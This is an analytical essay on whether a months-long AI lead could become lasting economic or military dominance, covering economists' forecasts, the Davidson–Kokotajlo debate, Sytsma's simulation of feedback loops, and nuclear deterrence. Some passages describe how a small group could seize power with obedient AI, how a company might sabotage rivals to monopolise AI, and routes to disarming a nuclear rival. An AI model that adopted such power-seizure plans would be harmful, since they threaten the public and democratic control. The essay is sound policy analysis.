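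### Do economists expect growth to accelerate?

Most economists do not expect anything this dramatic. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports on a survey of 69 economists that ended in February 2026. The median economist expected the American economy to grow by 2.5 percent a year. The median growth forecast for 2050 was only 3.5 percent even in a scenario where, by 2030, AI runs businesses as well as a competent chief executive and robots do nearly all industrial tasks faster than people.

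The economists were unsure about that scenario, and their 80 percent range for annual growth ran from 1 to 7 percent. Even at 7 percent, an economy takes about ten years to double. They cited ageing populations, slow adoption, and the time needed to build power plants and factories as limits on growth. Several doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none has.

Charles Jones attributes the slow growth to "weak links", tasks that machines can't do and that hold back a whole economy, as Amdahl's law describes for a single project. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he argues that growth will accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of these weak links. Jones and Tonetti apply the idea to American data in *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026). In their preliminary results, summarised in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk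 past each other* (2026), output is 4 percent higher by 2040, and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100.

Other models give much faster growth. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy in which AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors, and growth in the simulation becomes infinite within six years. Epoch AI added several obstacles to its own model, including uncertain investors and workers who can't change jobs, and still got explosive growth around the point when machines can do every economically valuable task.

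Epoch AI's result is compatible with Jones's argument, because rapid growth in both depends on automating nearly everything. They disagree much less than the forecasts suggest, and the open question is how soon the last tasks will be automated. Rapid growth would require robots to do most physical work, in addition to AGI.

If growth stays ordinary, AI will change the relative sizes of economies only slowly. *AI meets trade* (2026), an OECD study, estimates that AI will add between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points to annual growth in income per person, depending on the country. After a decade, a country at the top of that range would have gained about 9 percent relative to one at the bottom. The study also finds that countries slow to adopt AI can benefit from cheaper imports made with it.

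### Trade and foreign suppliers

Even if growth does become superexponential, the first difficulty is that countries trade, so the formula should apply to groups of trading partners. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it tried to grow alone while everyone else traded, the others would act as an economy three times its size and outgrow it.

Davidson concludes that the leader, or its bloc, needs more than half of world output. He thinks the United States might reach that share, because Britain's rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1 to 8 percent. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the country's share would rise from a quarter to about 73 percent. The same relative growth would take China from a fifth to two-thirds.

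The comparison with Britain is weak. Britain took 400 years to go from 1 to 8 percent of world output, which reduced everyone else's combined share by only about 7 percent. Going from 25 to 73 percent would reduce it by almost two-thirds. A country with a three-month lead would also have little time before its rivals had AGI too.

By Davidson's figures, an alliance of the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia would start with about 50.5 percent of world output. A majority this small would help very little. In his formula, a bloc that starts with 60 percent reaches 90 percent after growing 16-fold, while one that starts with 50.5 percent has to grow almost 400-fold. The alliance would also lose its majority if even one member left.

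The leader would also depend on foreign suppliers. No country can make advanced chips alone, and the United States would have to rediscover much of what the Dutch company ASML knows about chipmaking machines. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade cuts output to a third everywhere. The leader would still have more than half of the world's remaining output. Recovering from the threefold loss would take it about 19 months if its output doubled every year, or about seven weeks if it doubled every month.

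The leader might not have to cut off trade. If it could credibly threaten to, it might negotiate terms that let it keep growing faster than other countries. It could also withdraw from trade gradually.

This reply depends on both sides losing the same share of their output. If a bloc with 60 percent of world output lost two-thirds of it, and the rest of the world lost half, the two economies would be the same size.

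### Could the leader stop others from copying?

Davidson finds copying the hardest objection to answer. Imitation helped Japan and later China grow much faster than the United States for decades. Physical products may be even harder to protect than AI models, because anyone who buys a robot can take it apart.

When an American company sells a new machine to a German one, both profit, but other German companies also learn something about how the machine works. The seller loses nothing by this, so it has no reason to refuse the sale, even though the American share of future world output falls. To stop this knowledge from spreading, the government would have to block sales that both sides want to make.

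Davidson's main example is a German factory. If American AI were far ahead, the United States would have plenty of cognitive labour, but most of the world's factories, machines and manual workers would be elsewhere. American AI systems would therefore direct German workers to build robots with the equipment they already have. Those robots, and many of the robots they went on to build, would be in Germany. For this reason, he expects most manufacturing after AGI to take place outside the United States, even if the American lead is large.

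It is less clear who would profit. A single American AI company could charge monopoly prices and keep most of the gains, but if several competed, German manufacturers might keep most of the gains instead. American companies might also use their profits to buy the factories, or instruct their AI systems not to help foreigners copy anything.

American policy both spreads AI abroad and restricts it. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) asks whether AI will divide the world's economies as the Industrial Revolution did, and it describes a plan to achieve American dominance partly through technology exports. Those exports earn money and influence but also spread the technology, while the restrictions on chips for China give up some of that money and influence to slow the spread.

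Davidson sees two ways a leading country might try to outgrow the rest of the world. A small group could seize power in the United States, use obedient AI systems to run the government, and ban any trade that helped other countries catch up. More plausibly, the United States and its allies could extend the chip controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. If the United States tried to leave its democratic allies behind too, it would make everyone poorer, and he expects many Americans would oppose it.

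A delay in copying matters only as much as the growth that happens during it. Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, models a leading economy whose growth rises from 2 to 18 percent a year over 15 years, while poorer countries get the same boost ten years later. The delay leaves them with about a fifth of the income they would have had without it. The formula for the final ratio is:

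**income without the delay ÷ income with it = e^(growth boost × delay)**

With a boost of 16 percentage points, the ratio is e^1.6, or almost 5, for a delay of ten years and e^0.04, or about 1.04, for a delay of three months. Even with growth of 18 percent, a rival that copied everything within three months would fall only about 4 percent behind. The model assumes that growth levels off at 18 percent, so the gap would be larger if growth kept accelerating.

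### Would the winning bloc split?

Davidson's last objection is that people might refuse to join a bloc if they foresee that some of its members could later exclude the rest. Suppose 100 people each control an equal share of the economy. Fifty-one of them could trade only with each other and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on.

He thinks this would stop some blocs but not all. Members might accept the risk, as people who stage coups do, or use AI to make binding promises not to split. He finds two other replies more convincing. A bloc of democracies might share an ideology that no smaller group within it could use against the rest. If the winner were a single country, its government could stop part of the economy from breaking away.

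### Does copying run at human speed?

In the comments on the essay, Kokotajlo disagreed with Davidson about copying. He repeated his view that leaks and spying would speed up less than AI research, and thought the same of reverse engineering. He argued that even if China's AI made progress 100 times as fast as normal, American engineers would still need about as long as before to buy a new Chinese product, work out how it was made and set up production, and by then the product would be obsolete.

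He also expected spying to become much harder. Once AI did all the research, no human employee would know the important secrets, so a foreign agency would have nobody to recruit. He thought a developer could prevent leaks from AI systems far more easily than leaks from a whole industry of people.

Davidson accepted that there would be less spying, but doubted that spying had ever been the main way technology spread. Public announcements and products on sale probably mattered more. He also asked why AI would speed up invention but not imitation, which is easier because the imitator starts with clues.

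Kokotajlo and Davidson were imagining different rivals. Kokotajlo pictured a leader with superintelligence and followers with only human engineers. Davidson assumed that Germany could use Chinese AI, and perhaps American AI. Kokotajlo agreed that copying might go almost 100 times faster if every country had equally good AI, but he expected the followers' AI to be much worse when it mattered.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on agreements to restrain AI, contains a simple model of a leader and a follower. Each month, the follower advances through its own research and closes a fixed fraction of the gap by learning from the leader. Suppose the leader gains 2 points a month, the follower gains 1 from its own research, and learning from the leader closes 5 percent of the gap.

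| | Gap settles at | Follower is behind by |
|---|---|---|
| Research and copying at normal speed | 20 points | 10 months |
| Research 10 times faster, copying unchanged | 200 points | 10 months |
| Research and copying both 10 times faster | 20 points | 1 month |

Kokotajlo's view is close to the middle row, in which only the capability lead grows. Davidson's original view is close to the bottom row.

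Kokotajlo thought that with a six-month lead, China or "even maybe Israel" could outgrow everyone else, provided nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. He first assumed that Israel had 5 percent of the world's computing power and the United States had more than ten times as much, but then conceded that the United States would catch up quickly. So he instead assumed that Israel had superintelligence and that the United States needed six more months to get it.

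In Kokotajlo's story, Israel earns enormous sums from software, drugs and games and spends them on minerals and other materials. It converts its factories to make robots, and those robots build better factories. By the time the United States is converting its first factories, Israel is mass-producing advanced robots and weapons. At 100 times the normal speed, he says, six months is like a 50-year lead. He accepts that Israel would eventually have to take territory or expand into space, because otherwise the rest of the world would catch up.

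The story requires factories, not only research, to move extraordinarily fast. Israel produces about half a percent of world output. To reach half within six months, it would have to double its output about every 24 days, even if every other economy stood still. If robots and factories take a year to double, as Forethought and Binder estimate for the early stages, a six-month head start multiplies the leader's stock of them by only about 1.4.

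Davidson accepted part of the argument. He estimated that if software improved as quickly as in AI 2027, a six-month lead could be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast and much smarter. German companies using Chinese AI might then be too slow to copy American products. But he expected software progress to hit limits eventually. Germany would then get AI about as good as the leader's, and it could still catch up if most of the industrial growth was still to come.

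He also doubted that Israel as a country would win. Unless the government and the AI company acted as one, the company would do most of its business abroad, because most customers and suppliers are there. Foreign governments could tax whatever it produced in their countries. A supplier such as ASML could demand a large share of the profits, or wait six months and work with the follower instead.

Kokotajlo replied that a superintelligent AI could get around ASML by stealing its data, hiring away its staff or paying its suppliers more. Davidson thought that much of the company's knowledge was offline or in people's heads, and that replacing it would take many months. He considered sabotage Kokotajlo's strongest argument. If the leader could stop everyone else from building superintelligence for years, ASML would gain nothing by waiting.

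Kokotajlo and Davidson agreed that self-copying nanotechnology could be a way around the slow growth of factories. Both put the chance above 5 percent that superintelligent AI could invent it in less than three months by running experiments in thousands of laboratories at once, and Kokotajlo put the chance below 50 percent. Neither had evidence from anything similar, so their estimates mostly reflect how hard the possibility is to rule out.

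### Taking the resources of space

Even a country with 90 percent of world output might not keep that share. Once its technology reached the limits of what is possible, other countries would catch up. Davidson's second argument is that the leader could prevent this by taking unclaimed resources, especially in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so capturing the rest could in principle increase output a billionfold, if raw materials did not run short.

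Claiming resources in space would not necessarily increase the leader's share. A country with 60 percent of world output might be able to claim only 60 percent of the solar system, especially if other countries saw what was coming and resisted. But a country that had already reached 90 percent could take 90 percent of the resources, and its rivals could not get them back by copying its technology.

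The leader could increase its share if the first to reach resources in space could take nearly all of them. Davidson leaves open whether that would be possible. Kokotajlo expects whoever builds the spacecraft to decide who owns what. Davidson suggested that countries that had grown rich by supplying the leader could buy their own spacecraft, but Kokotajlo answered that the leader would refuse to sell any.

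The argument helps explain how a temporary lead could become permanent, but it doesn't show that a short lead would be enough. The leader would still have to be ahead when large-scale industry in space became possible, and a rival only three months behind could probably launch its own machines before the leader had claimed much.

### Could one company do it?

Davidson considers this unlikely but "strikingly plausible". A company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It might get one by automating its research before anyone else, then buying most of the world's AI chips, winning favourable laws or sabotaging its rivals. It would then control nearly all the world's cognitive labour, but would also need more than half of the world's physical capital (factories, machines, buildings and so on).

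He puts that capital at about $400 trillion, four times the world's annual output. Suppose the company acquires $1 trillion of it and then has nine months before it loses its monopoly. If its machines could copy themselves every month, its capital would double nine times, to $512 trillion. If they took a year to double, his estimate for the period just after AGI, it would have only about $1.7 trillion.

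A trillion dollars is also a generous starting assumption, since it is more than seven times the cash and short-term investments that Anthropic held in June 2026. Even so, the company would have to double its capital every ten or eleven days to turn $1 trillion into $400 trillion during a three-month lead.

Davidson later decided that his calculation started from too early a point. The company would keep its advantage until software progress ran into its limits and others caught up, and by then its AI would be much better at designing machines than the first AGI. In the comments, he suggested a six-month lead, $250 billion of capital and robots that double every month at first and faster later. If the doubling stayed monthly, the $250 billion would grow to $16 trillion in six months, so the outcome would depend almost entirely on how much the doubling sped up. He still thought the company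 was unlikely to succeed.

A company would have one advantage over a country, in that its managers could refuse any deal that helped others copy its technology. But it would depend on a government that could tax it, break it up or take it over. That government would have strong reasons to act long before the company owned half the world's factories, since factories that can build robots can also build weapons.

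## How long must a head start last to become permanent? A simulation

A simulation by the economist Tobias Sytsma suggests that no particular length guarantees a permanent lead. A three-month head start grows into overwhelming economic dominance in some runs, while a two-year head start fades in others. The outcome depends mainly on whether each gain helps the leader make the next one faster than the follower can catch up.

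The simulation in Sytsma's *Decisive Economic Advantage*, which RAND published in February 2026, follows two economies for 20 years. Sytsma looks at how better AI, wider use of AI and more hardware reinforce one another, whereas Davidson's argument, written for Forethought, is about economies that grow faster because they are bigger.

### What counts as a head start

In this model, a head start is a period of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months in which the leader's technology, use of AI and hardware all get a boost, for example because it has better research organisations or fewer regulations. These figures are how long the boost lasts, not how many months ahead the leader is. The boost then fades, and the simulation shows whether the gap it opened grows or shrinks.

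Sytsma measures gaps in natural logarithms. At a gap of 0.1, the leader is about 10 percent ahead, at 0.7 it is twice as good, and at 4.6 it is 100 times as good. He draws the size of each boost at random between 0 and 1 per year. At the middle value of 0.5, three months of extra growth put the leader about 13 percent ahead, and 24 months make it 2.7 times as good, before any feedback.

If AI capability doubles every four months, a three-month clock-time lead makes the leader 1.7 times as capable as its rival. In the model, even the largest boost makes the leader's "technology" only 1.28 times its rival's after three months. The one-year results may therefore be a better guide to a three-month clock-time lead. However, Sytsma's "technology" means how productive AI makes an economy, which could grow more slowly than AI capability.

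### The three equations

Δx is the gap in technology, Δz the gap in deployment (how widely each economy uses AI) and Δh the gap in hardware. They change each year as follows:

**change in Δx = φ + λx × Δx + β × min(Δz, Δh)**

**change in Δz = ξ + ρ × Δx + λz × Δz − τ × max(Δz − Δh, 0)**

**change in Δh = ψ + μ × Δy + λh × Δh**

The first terms, φ, ξ and ψ, are the temporary boosts. The three λ terms determine whether each gap shrinks or grows on its own. A negative λ means the follower catches up, for example by copying or by building its own data centres. If λx is −0.14, half of the technology gap disappears in about five years. A positive λx means better AI helps the leader improve its AI further, so the technology gap widens.

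The remaining terms connect the gaps. Using AI more widely teaches the leader how to improve it (β), and better AI is worth using in more places (ρ). But the leader can't run more AI than its hardware allows, so the term with τ holds deployment back when it outgrows hardware. The leader also learns only from the AI it runs, so the first equation uses the smaller of Δz and Δh. A richer leader can buy more hardware (μ).

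Δy is the gap in income per person. If investment responds quickly and hardware is plentiful, Δy equals Δx + Δz. If investment responds slowly, Δy is at first only 70 percent of that sum, and the rest follows over several years as companies build factories and buy machines for the new technology.

### When does a gap feed itself?

Once the boosts have faded, the gap grows under either of two conditions, depending on whether the leader has enough hardware:

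- **Plenty of hardware:** β × ρ > λx × λz
- **Scarce hardware:** β × μ > λx × (λh + μ)

The left side of each condition is the strength of a loop that widens the gap, and the right side is the strength of catch-up. With plenty of hardware, better AI leads to wider use, which leads to better AI. With scarce hardware, the loop also depends on income, because the leader must earn the money for more chips before it can use its AI more widely. The second condition is exact only when investment responds quickly.

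In one of several cases Sytsma works through, which he calls a "stable gap", β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4, μ is 0.05, and all three λs are −0.15. With plenty of hardware, the gap grows because 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 is greater than 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225.

For example, a technology gap of 0.1 adds 0.04 a year to the deployment gap. The deployment gap levels off at about 0.27, where catch-up cancels the addition. At that level, it adds about 0.053 a year to the technology gap, while catch-up removes only 0.015, so the technology gap grows.

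With scarce hardware, the same technology gap supports a hardware gap of only 0.05. That adds 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 a year to the technology gap, while catch-up removes 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.015, so the technology gap shrinks.

In this case, hardware becomes scarce even if it is plentiful at first. After a six-month head start at the middle rate, all three gaps are about 0.25. Under the equations, the deployment gap then grows by about 0.06 a year while the hardware gap shrinks slightly, so the leader soon wants to run more AI than its chips can support.

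When hardware is scarce, the gap shrinks so slowly that a follower would hardly notice the difference between it and a permanent one. Solving the equations gives a half-life of about 32 years once the gap has settled into this decline. The gap would grow if investment were slightly higher, with μ at 0.065 instead of 0.05.

The table applies both conditions to the four cases for which Sytsma gives numbers.

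| Case | β × ρ against λx × λz | With plenty of hardware | β × μ against λx × (λh + μ) | With scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.005 < 0.0625 | Shrinks | 0.0005 < 0.06 | Shrinks |
| Stable gap | 0.08 > 0.0225 | Grows | 0.01 < 0.015 | Shrinks |
| Development flywheel | 0.81 > 0.04 | Grows | 0.09 > 0.02 | Grows |
| Intelligence explosion | 0.01 > −0.01 | Grows | 0.015 > 0.005 | Grows |

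In the flywheel case, the follower catches up in technology faster than in the stable-gap case, but the leader learns so much from using its AI that the gap still grows. A lasting lead therefore doesn't require an intelligence explosion. In the last case, both loops are weak, but a positive λx compensates for their weakness.

### What happened in the simulation

Few of these parameters have known values, so Sytsma chose a range for each and drew values from it at random. He ran the model 4,000 times, or 500 times for each combination of head start and investment speed.

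He counts a leader as extremely dominant if its income per person is at least 100 times the follower's by year 20. That is four times the gap between Britain and Mali today. If the two countries had equal populations, a leader spending 10 percent of its income on AI hardware would spend ten times the follower's entire income every year. To reach that gap from equality, the leader's income would have to grow about 26 percent a year faster than the follower's.

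| Head start | Gap shrinks, fast investment | 100-fold gap, fast investment | Gap shrinks, slow investment | 100-fold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 45.8% | 23.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 52.8% | 22.2% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 56.6% | 20.0% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 62.0% | 20.2% | 58.4% |

The gap shrinks in about 20 percent of runs regardless of how long the head start lasts, because neither condition depends on the length or size of the boost. Even a two-year head start fades if the feedback is too weak.

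A longer head start makes a 100-fold gap more likely by year 20. At the middle rate, three months of boosts leave an income gap of about 0.25, which has to double a little over four times to reach 4.6, the level of a 100-fold gap. After 24 months of boosts, the gap is about 2 and has to double only a little more than once. If each doubling takes five years, the longer head start leads to a 100-fold gap in about six years, while the shorter one just misses the 20-year limit. Many of the runs that reach a 100-fold gap by year 20 only because of a longer head start would probably have reached it later anyway.

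Slow investment also mostly delays the result. It gives the follower more time, but a gap that feeds itself keeps growing.

### Which feedback produced the extreme cases?

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 (96 percent) had a positive λx. They took about ten years on average, and Sytsma writes in the geopoliticsagi newsletter that the fastest took about three years. So even when a three-month head start leads to overwhelming dominance in this model, it takes years, not weeks.

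The other 82 runs reached that point without self-reinforcing AI progress, typically in about 14.5 years. In 80 of them, the leader spent its extra income on hardware, used its AI more widely and learned from that use. Scarce hardware slows such a leader but also protects its lead, because a poorer follower can't afford to build as much.

Only two runs depended solely on the feedback loop between use and learning. In most others, deployment soon outgrew the hardware, as in the stable-gap case, and the gap could then widen further only through investment. The essay suggests that a country good at building and using AI on a large scale, such as China, could therefore gain a lasting advantage without the best models.

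### Can the follower stop it late?

Sytsma also tested what happens if the follower waits to act until the leader's income is five times its own. He repeated the extreme runs from that point with two policies, each in a weak, medium and strong version.

"Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to chips and slows its research and hardware construction. The medium version cuts β and μ by 20 percent, lowers λx by 0.04 and λh by 0.02, and raises τ by 40 percent. "Ecosystem containment" uses standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. Its medium version cuts β by 10 percent and ρ by 20 percent, and lowers λz by 0.02. The weak versions halve these changes, and the strong versions multiply them by 1.5.

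The table shows how often each policy prevented a 100-fold gap by year 20.

| Policy | AI progress reinforces itself? | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | Yes | 3.0% | 6.2% | 11.5% |
| Denial | No | 30.1% | 67.5% | 92.8% |
| Containment | Yes | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Containment | No | 9.6% | 14.5% | 19.3% |

Denial rarely works against self-reinforcing AI progress because it leaves most of the feedback in place. If λx is 0.3, even strong denial reduces it only to 0.24. Where the 100-fold gap still occurred, strong denial delayed it by an average of 1.3 years. Waiting for a fivefold gap also means starting late, because the logarithm of the gap then needs to double only about one and a half more times for the gap to reach 100-fold.

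Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. This fits the runs with self-reinforcing progress, where strong denial prevented about 25 percent of the extreme outcomes if it started early. It fits the other runs less well, because in those runs strong denial worked about equally well over a range of early starting points, and at the fivefold gap it succeeded three times as often as weak denial. These results come from only about 80 runs.

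The test also assumes that the follower can impose such restrictions. With the American chip controls on China, the leader is restricting the follower. A country with a fifth of its rival's income might not control anything the rival badly needs.

### Why the percentages are not probabilities

Each percentage is a share of the combinations of assumptions in the simulation. Sytsma chose the ranges to explore many possibilities, not to reflect how likely each one is. The 46 percent in the first row is therefore not the probability that a three-month head start leads to permanent dominance.

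The range for λx matters most. The simulation draws λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, and this choice of range alone makes AI progress self-reinforcing in 62.5 percent of the draws. The evidence that AI progress is self-reinforcing, including the estimates by Cunningham and colleagues, is much too weak to justify a probability that high.

Readers can reweight these results by how likely they think it is that λx is positive, meaning that AI progress reinforces itself. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive λx, and 1,942 of these, or 78 percent, reached a 100-fold gap. Only 82 of the other 1,500 or so did, or about 5.5 percent. A reader who thinks there is a 10 percent chance that λx is positive, and accepts all the other ranges, should expect a 100-fold gap about 13 percent of the time (0.1 × 78 + 0.9 × 5.5), compared with about half the time in the simulation.

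The other ranges also make a growing gap more likely. Sytsma draws β and ρ evenly from 0 to 1, and says there is no evidence for estimating either. When λx is negative, the right side of the condition for plentiful hardware can't exceed 0.30 × 0.36, or about 0.11. The product of β and ρ is above that in roughly 65 percent of random pairs. So with plenty of hardware, most draws would produce a growing gap even if the follower caught up as fast as the ranges allow.

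A growing gap can also be small. In the runs where the gap grew but stayed below 100-fold, the leader's income after 20 years was on average only about 30 percent higher than the follower's. Few people would call that dominance, though it might matter a great deal in a long rivalry.

### Are the assumptions about catch-up realistic?

At the simulation's fastest rate of technological catch-up (λx = −0.30), the gap takes 2.3 years to halve. Sytsma bases the range of rates on how quickly the value of past research declines, not on how quickly AI companies have copied one another.

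*Agreements Have a Clock* assumes much faster copying. It closes 10.6 percent of the capability gap each month, which would halve a fixed gap in about six and a half months. At that speed, the gap in the stable case would shrink even with plenty of hardware, because a catch-up rate of about 1.28 a year raises the right side of the condition from 0.0225 to 0.19, well above 0.08. Li Gan, who wrote the paper, chose the rate to match other people's judgments about a follower six months behind, so it is illustrative rather than measured. The faster rate fits the record of AI models better, but Sytsma's technology gap covers a whole economy, where copying may well take longer.

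The hardware range comes from construction times, which may be too long for a follower that builds as fast as Taiwan. Faster construction would make λh more negative, so the leader would find it harder to keep the gap growing through investment.

Sytsma also keeps the rate of catch-up the same no matter how far behind the follower is. In reality, a follower that is far behind has more to copy and more reason to try. He acknowledges that if catch-up sped up as the gap widened, a gap that grows without limit in his model could instead level off at a very large size.

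The model also assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly, so it has none of the weak links that Jones expects to hold back growth. Sytsma tries a version in which AI and people are imperfect substitutes. While people still do much of the work, running more AI adds less to output, which weakens every feedback loop that depends on deployment. But he finds that this does not necessarily shrink the final income gap, because the effect depends on how much AI each side already uses.

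### How long does the leader have the feedback to itself?

Sytsma bases the upper limit for λx on AI software that doubles in efficiency every six months, a growth rate of about 1.4 a year in natural logarithms. He assumes that automated research makes progress four times as fast, which adds three times the original rate. He also assumes that half of software progress matters for the wider economy, and that a quarter of the speed-up remains as a lasting difference between the leader and the follower. This gives 3 × 1.4 × 0.5 × 0.25, or about 0.53, which he rounds down to 0.5.

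The result is an amount of extra growth per year, but the model multiplies this amount by the size of the existing technology gap. The model therefore matches this calculation only when the gap is 1, meaning that the leader's technology is 2.7 times as good. The leader pulls away more slowly than the calculation implies when the gap is smaller, and faster when it is larger. Most of the increase to a 100-fold income gap can happen while the technology gap is above 1.

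The calculation also assumes that only the leader has automated its research, and the simulation then holds λx constant for 20 years. If the leader alone had the full feedback of 0.5 for just three months before the follower also automated its research, a technology gap of 13 percent would grow to about 15 percent.

Sytsma assumes a single fourfold speed-up rather than a growing one, so a faster intelligence explosion could do much more in three months. But at the speeds he simulates, a short lead becomes a 100-fold gap only if the follower goes years without the same feedback.

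## Could a short lead be turned into military or political control?

A short lead probably could not be turned into control over a country that has nuclear weapons. The leading country would have to remove its rival's ability to strike back, and most ways of doing so need satellites, drones or interceptors that take years to build. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years and never gained control over the Soviet Union. A small group might find it easier to seize power inside the leading country, where it would not have to defeat a foreign nuclear force. Even if the leading country could not dominate its rivals, they may fear that it could and act on that fear.

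### What military dominance requires

Nuclear powers deter each other with the threat of a second strike, in which a country that has suffered a nuclear attack destroys much of the attacker's territory. A few surviving submarines are enough, even if the country has lost its army and every missile on land. In Lawfare, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib conclude that if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner of the race will not "rule the world". Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, interviewed by Rodriguez, say that if AI does undermine deterrence, one state could become unrivalled in its ability to threaten and coerce others.

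Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, lists what an attacker would have to manage all at once:

- keep the rival from launching its missiles as soon as it detects the attack
- find and destroy its submarines within minutes
- find and destroy its mobile launchers
- hit its hardened silos almost directly
- shoot down any missiles that survive
- overcome its own leaders' reluctance to use nuclear weapons

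An attack meant to destroy a rival's nuclear forces has to be almost perfect. Suppose the rival has 100 submarines, launchers and silos, and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. If these chances are independent, the attacker destroys all 100 only about 37 percent of the time (0.99^100). To have a 99 percent chance of destroying them all, it would need a 99.99 percent chance of destroying each one. Missile defence lowers this requirement, but a single warhead that gets through can destroy a city.

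*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets two conditions for superintelligence to give its first developer a decisive military advantage. It must bring an extremely rapid leap in military power, because rivals could match or interrupt a gradual improvement. It must also undermine nuclear deterrents. The assumption that superintelligence would meet these conditions comes from people who want the United States to race. Katzke and Futerman don't endorse it, but they argue that anyone who accepts it should fear the race. They are less sure that AGI would give a decisive advantage, since a country might benefit from AGI mainly by spreading it through its economy.

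### Aschenbrenner and the Gulf War

Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would meet both conditions. In *Situational Awareness*, he expects billions of automated scientists and engineers to make a century of military progress in less than a decade. His main historical comparison is the Gulf War of 1991, when the American-led coalition had weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the coalition defeated it in a 100-hour ground war. Iraq lost more than 3,000 tanks, while the coalition lost 31.

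The comparison fits a lead of years much better than a lead of months. A century of progress in a decade is ten times the normal pace. At that pace, a lead of two or three years would equal the coalition's 20 to 30 years, but three months would equal only two and a half years. For three months to equal 20 to 30 years, military technology would have to advance 80 to 120 times as fast as normal.

The coalition also had large numbers of its better weapons before the war, and it still spent more than five months moving forces to the Gulf and over five weeks bombing Iraq before the 100-hour ground war began. A leader in AGI whose agents had only designed better weapons would be in a much weaker position.

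Above all, Iraq had no nuclear weapons with which to destroy its attacker's cities in return. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* quotes a comparison in which a country with sole possession of superintelligence is as overwhelming as the conquistadors were to the Aztecs, who also could not retaliate in this way.

Aschenbrenner suggests that with a lead of a couple of years, better sensors could find nuclear-armed submarines, millions of mouse-sized drones could sabotage missiles on the ground, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. For a lead of only months, he relies on hacking that shuts down the rival's military, smaller swarms of drones that threaten its leaders, or engineered diseases. The drones and diseases could kill a great many people without stopping the submarines from firing. A country can also prepare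 for the loss of its leaders, as the Soviet Union did with its "dead hand" system. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites that system as a precedent for automating the decision to launch.

### Could the leader disarm a nuclear power within months?

Cyberattacks are the route most likely to fit into a few months, because agents can write the software without building anything physical. The difficulty is getting that software into early-warning, command and launch systems, some of which aren't connected to the internet, and keeping the access undetected until the day of the attack. The attacker could rehearse on copies of these systems only if it knew exactly how the originals worked. A success rate of around 30 percent, like GPT-6 Astra's on a complex simulated attack, would be far too low.

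Pimpale thinks it unlikely that an attacker could hack a launch-on-warning system outright, but expects that AI could help confuse or delay it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that states with strong cyber forces have caused surprisingly little serious damage with them, even in wars. Superhuman hackers might cause far more. If they could shut down a rival's power grid or ground its aircraft, the leader would have a frightening means of blackmail, but the rival would still have nuclear weapons and perhaps a stronger reason to use them.

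New weapons and sensors could do more, but someone would have to build them first. Pimpale describes a network of radar satellites that would spot the wakes of moving submarines, laser satellites that could detect submarines within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather, and underwater drones that would follow the submarines the satellites found. Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit would shoot down any missiles that survived. The United States already plans parts of this system and expects to launch the first of its radar satellites in 2028. Pimpale thinks AI could make the whole system affordable by the mid-2030s.

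He bases this on costs. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, defence is too expensive to sustain. If AI cuts the price of the interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missile still costs $1 million, the leader can afford to build more interceptors than its rival can build missiles.

Pimpale uses a hundredfold cut in costs only as an illustration, but even the tenfold cut he forecasts looks optimistic. At two rocket companies whose accounts he examines, research, development and administration make up between half and 70 percent of spending. If AI did all this work for free, total costs would fall to between a third and a half of their current level. To reach a tenth, AI would also have to remove 70 to 80 percent of the cost of making the products, which includes welding, assembly and materials. Some of that is possible, because production also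 involves engineers and because the price of parts includes the cost of designing and testing them. For example, Pimpale notes that a device that determines which way a satellite is facing can cost more than $100,000, although its components may cost a few thousand.

The rival could respond while the leader was building. James Fearon, a political scientist, argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that AGI will not make a reliable disarming strike possible. The defender can use decoys, move its launchers at random, keep its networks offline and find other ways to deliver its weapons. The attacker can never test its plan under real conditions. Pimpale replies, in effect, that a rival with weaker AI would pay more for each countermeasure than the leader would pay to defeat it. That may be true of silos and submarines,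 but it is much less clear for decoys.

Better planning needs the least hardware. An AI strategist would need only good intelligence about the rival and commanders willing to take its advice, so the leading side could have one within weeks. It might win battles with existing forces or spot a chance that human officers had missed. But even a brilliant strategist can't locate a submarine that no sensor has detected, or predict where a missile launcher will go if its crew chooses the route at random.

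All these routes also depend on how far ahead the leader is. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe AI progress as a series of capability levels. They argue that dominance might require the leader to be on level 30 while its rival is on level 15, whereas they think people who favour racing imagine a level that gives dominance over anyone just one level below. A three-month lead could produce a 15-level gap only if AI were improving extremely quickly.

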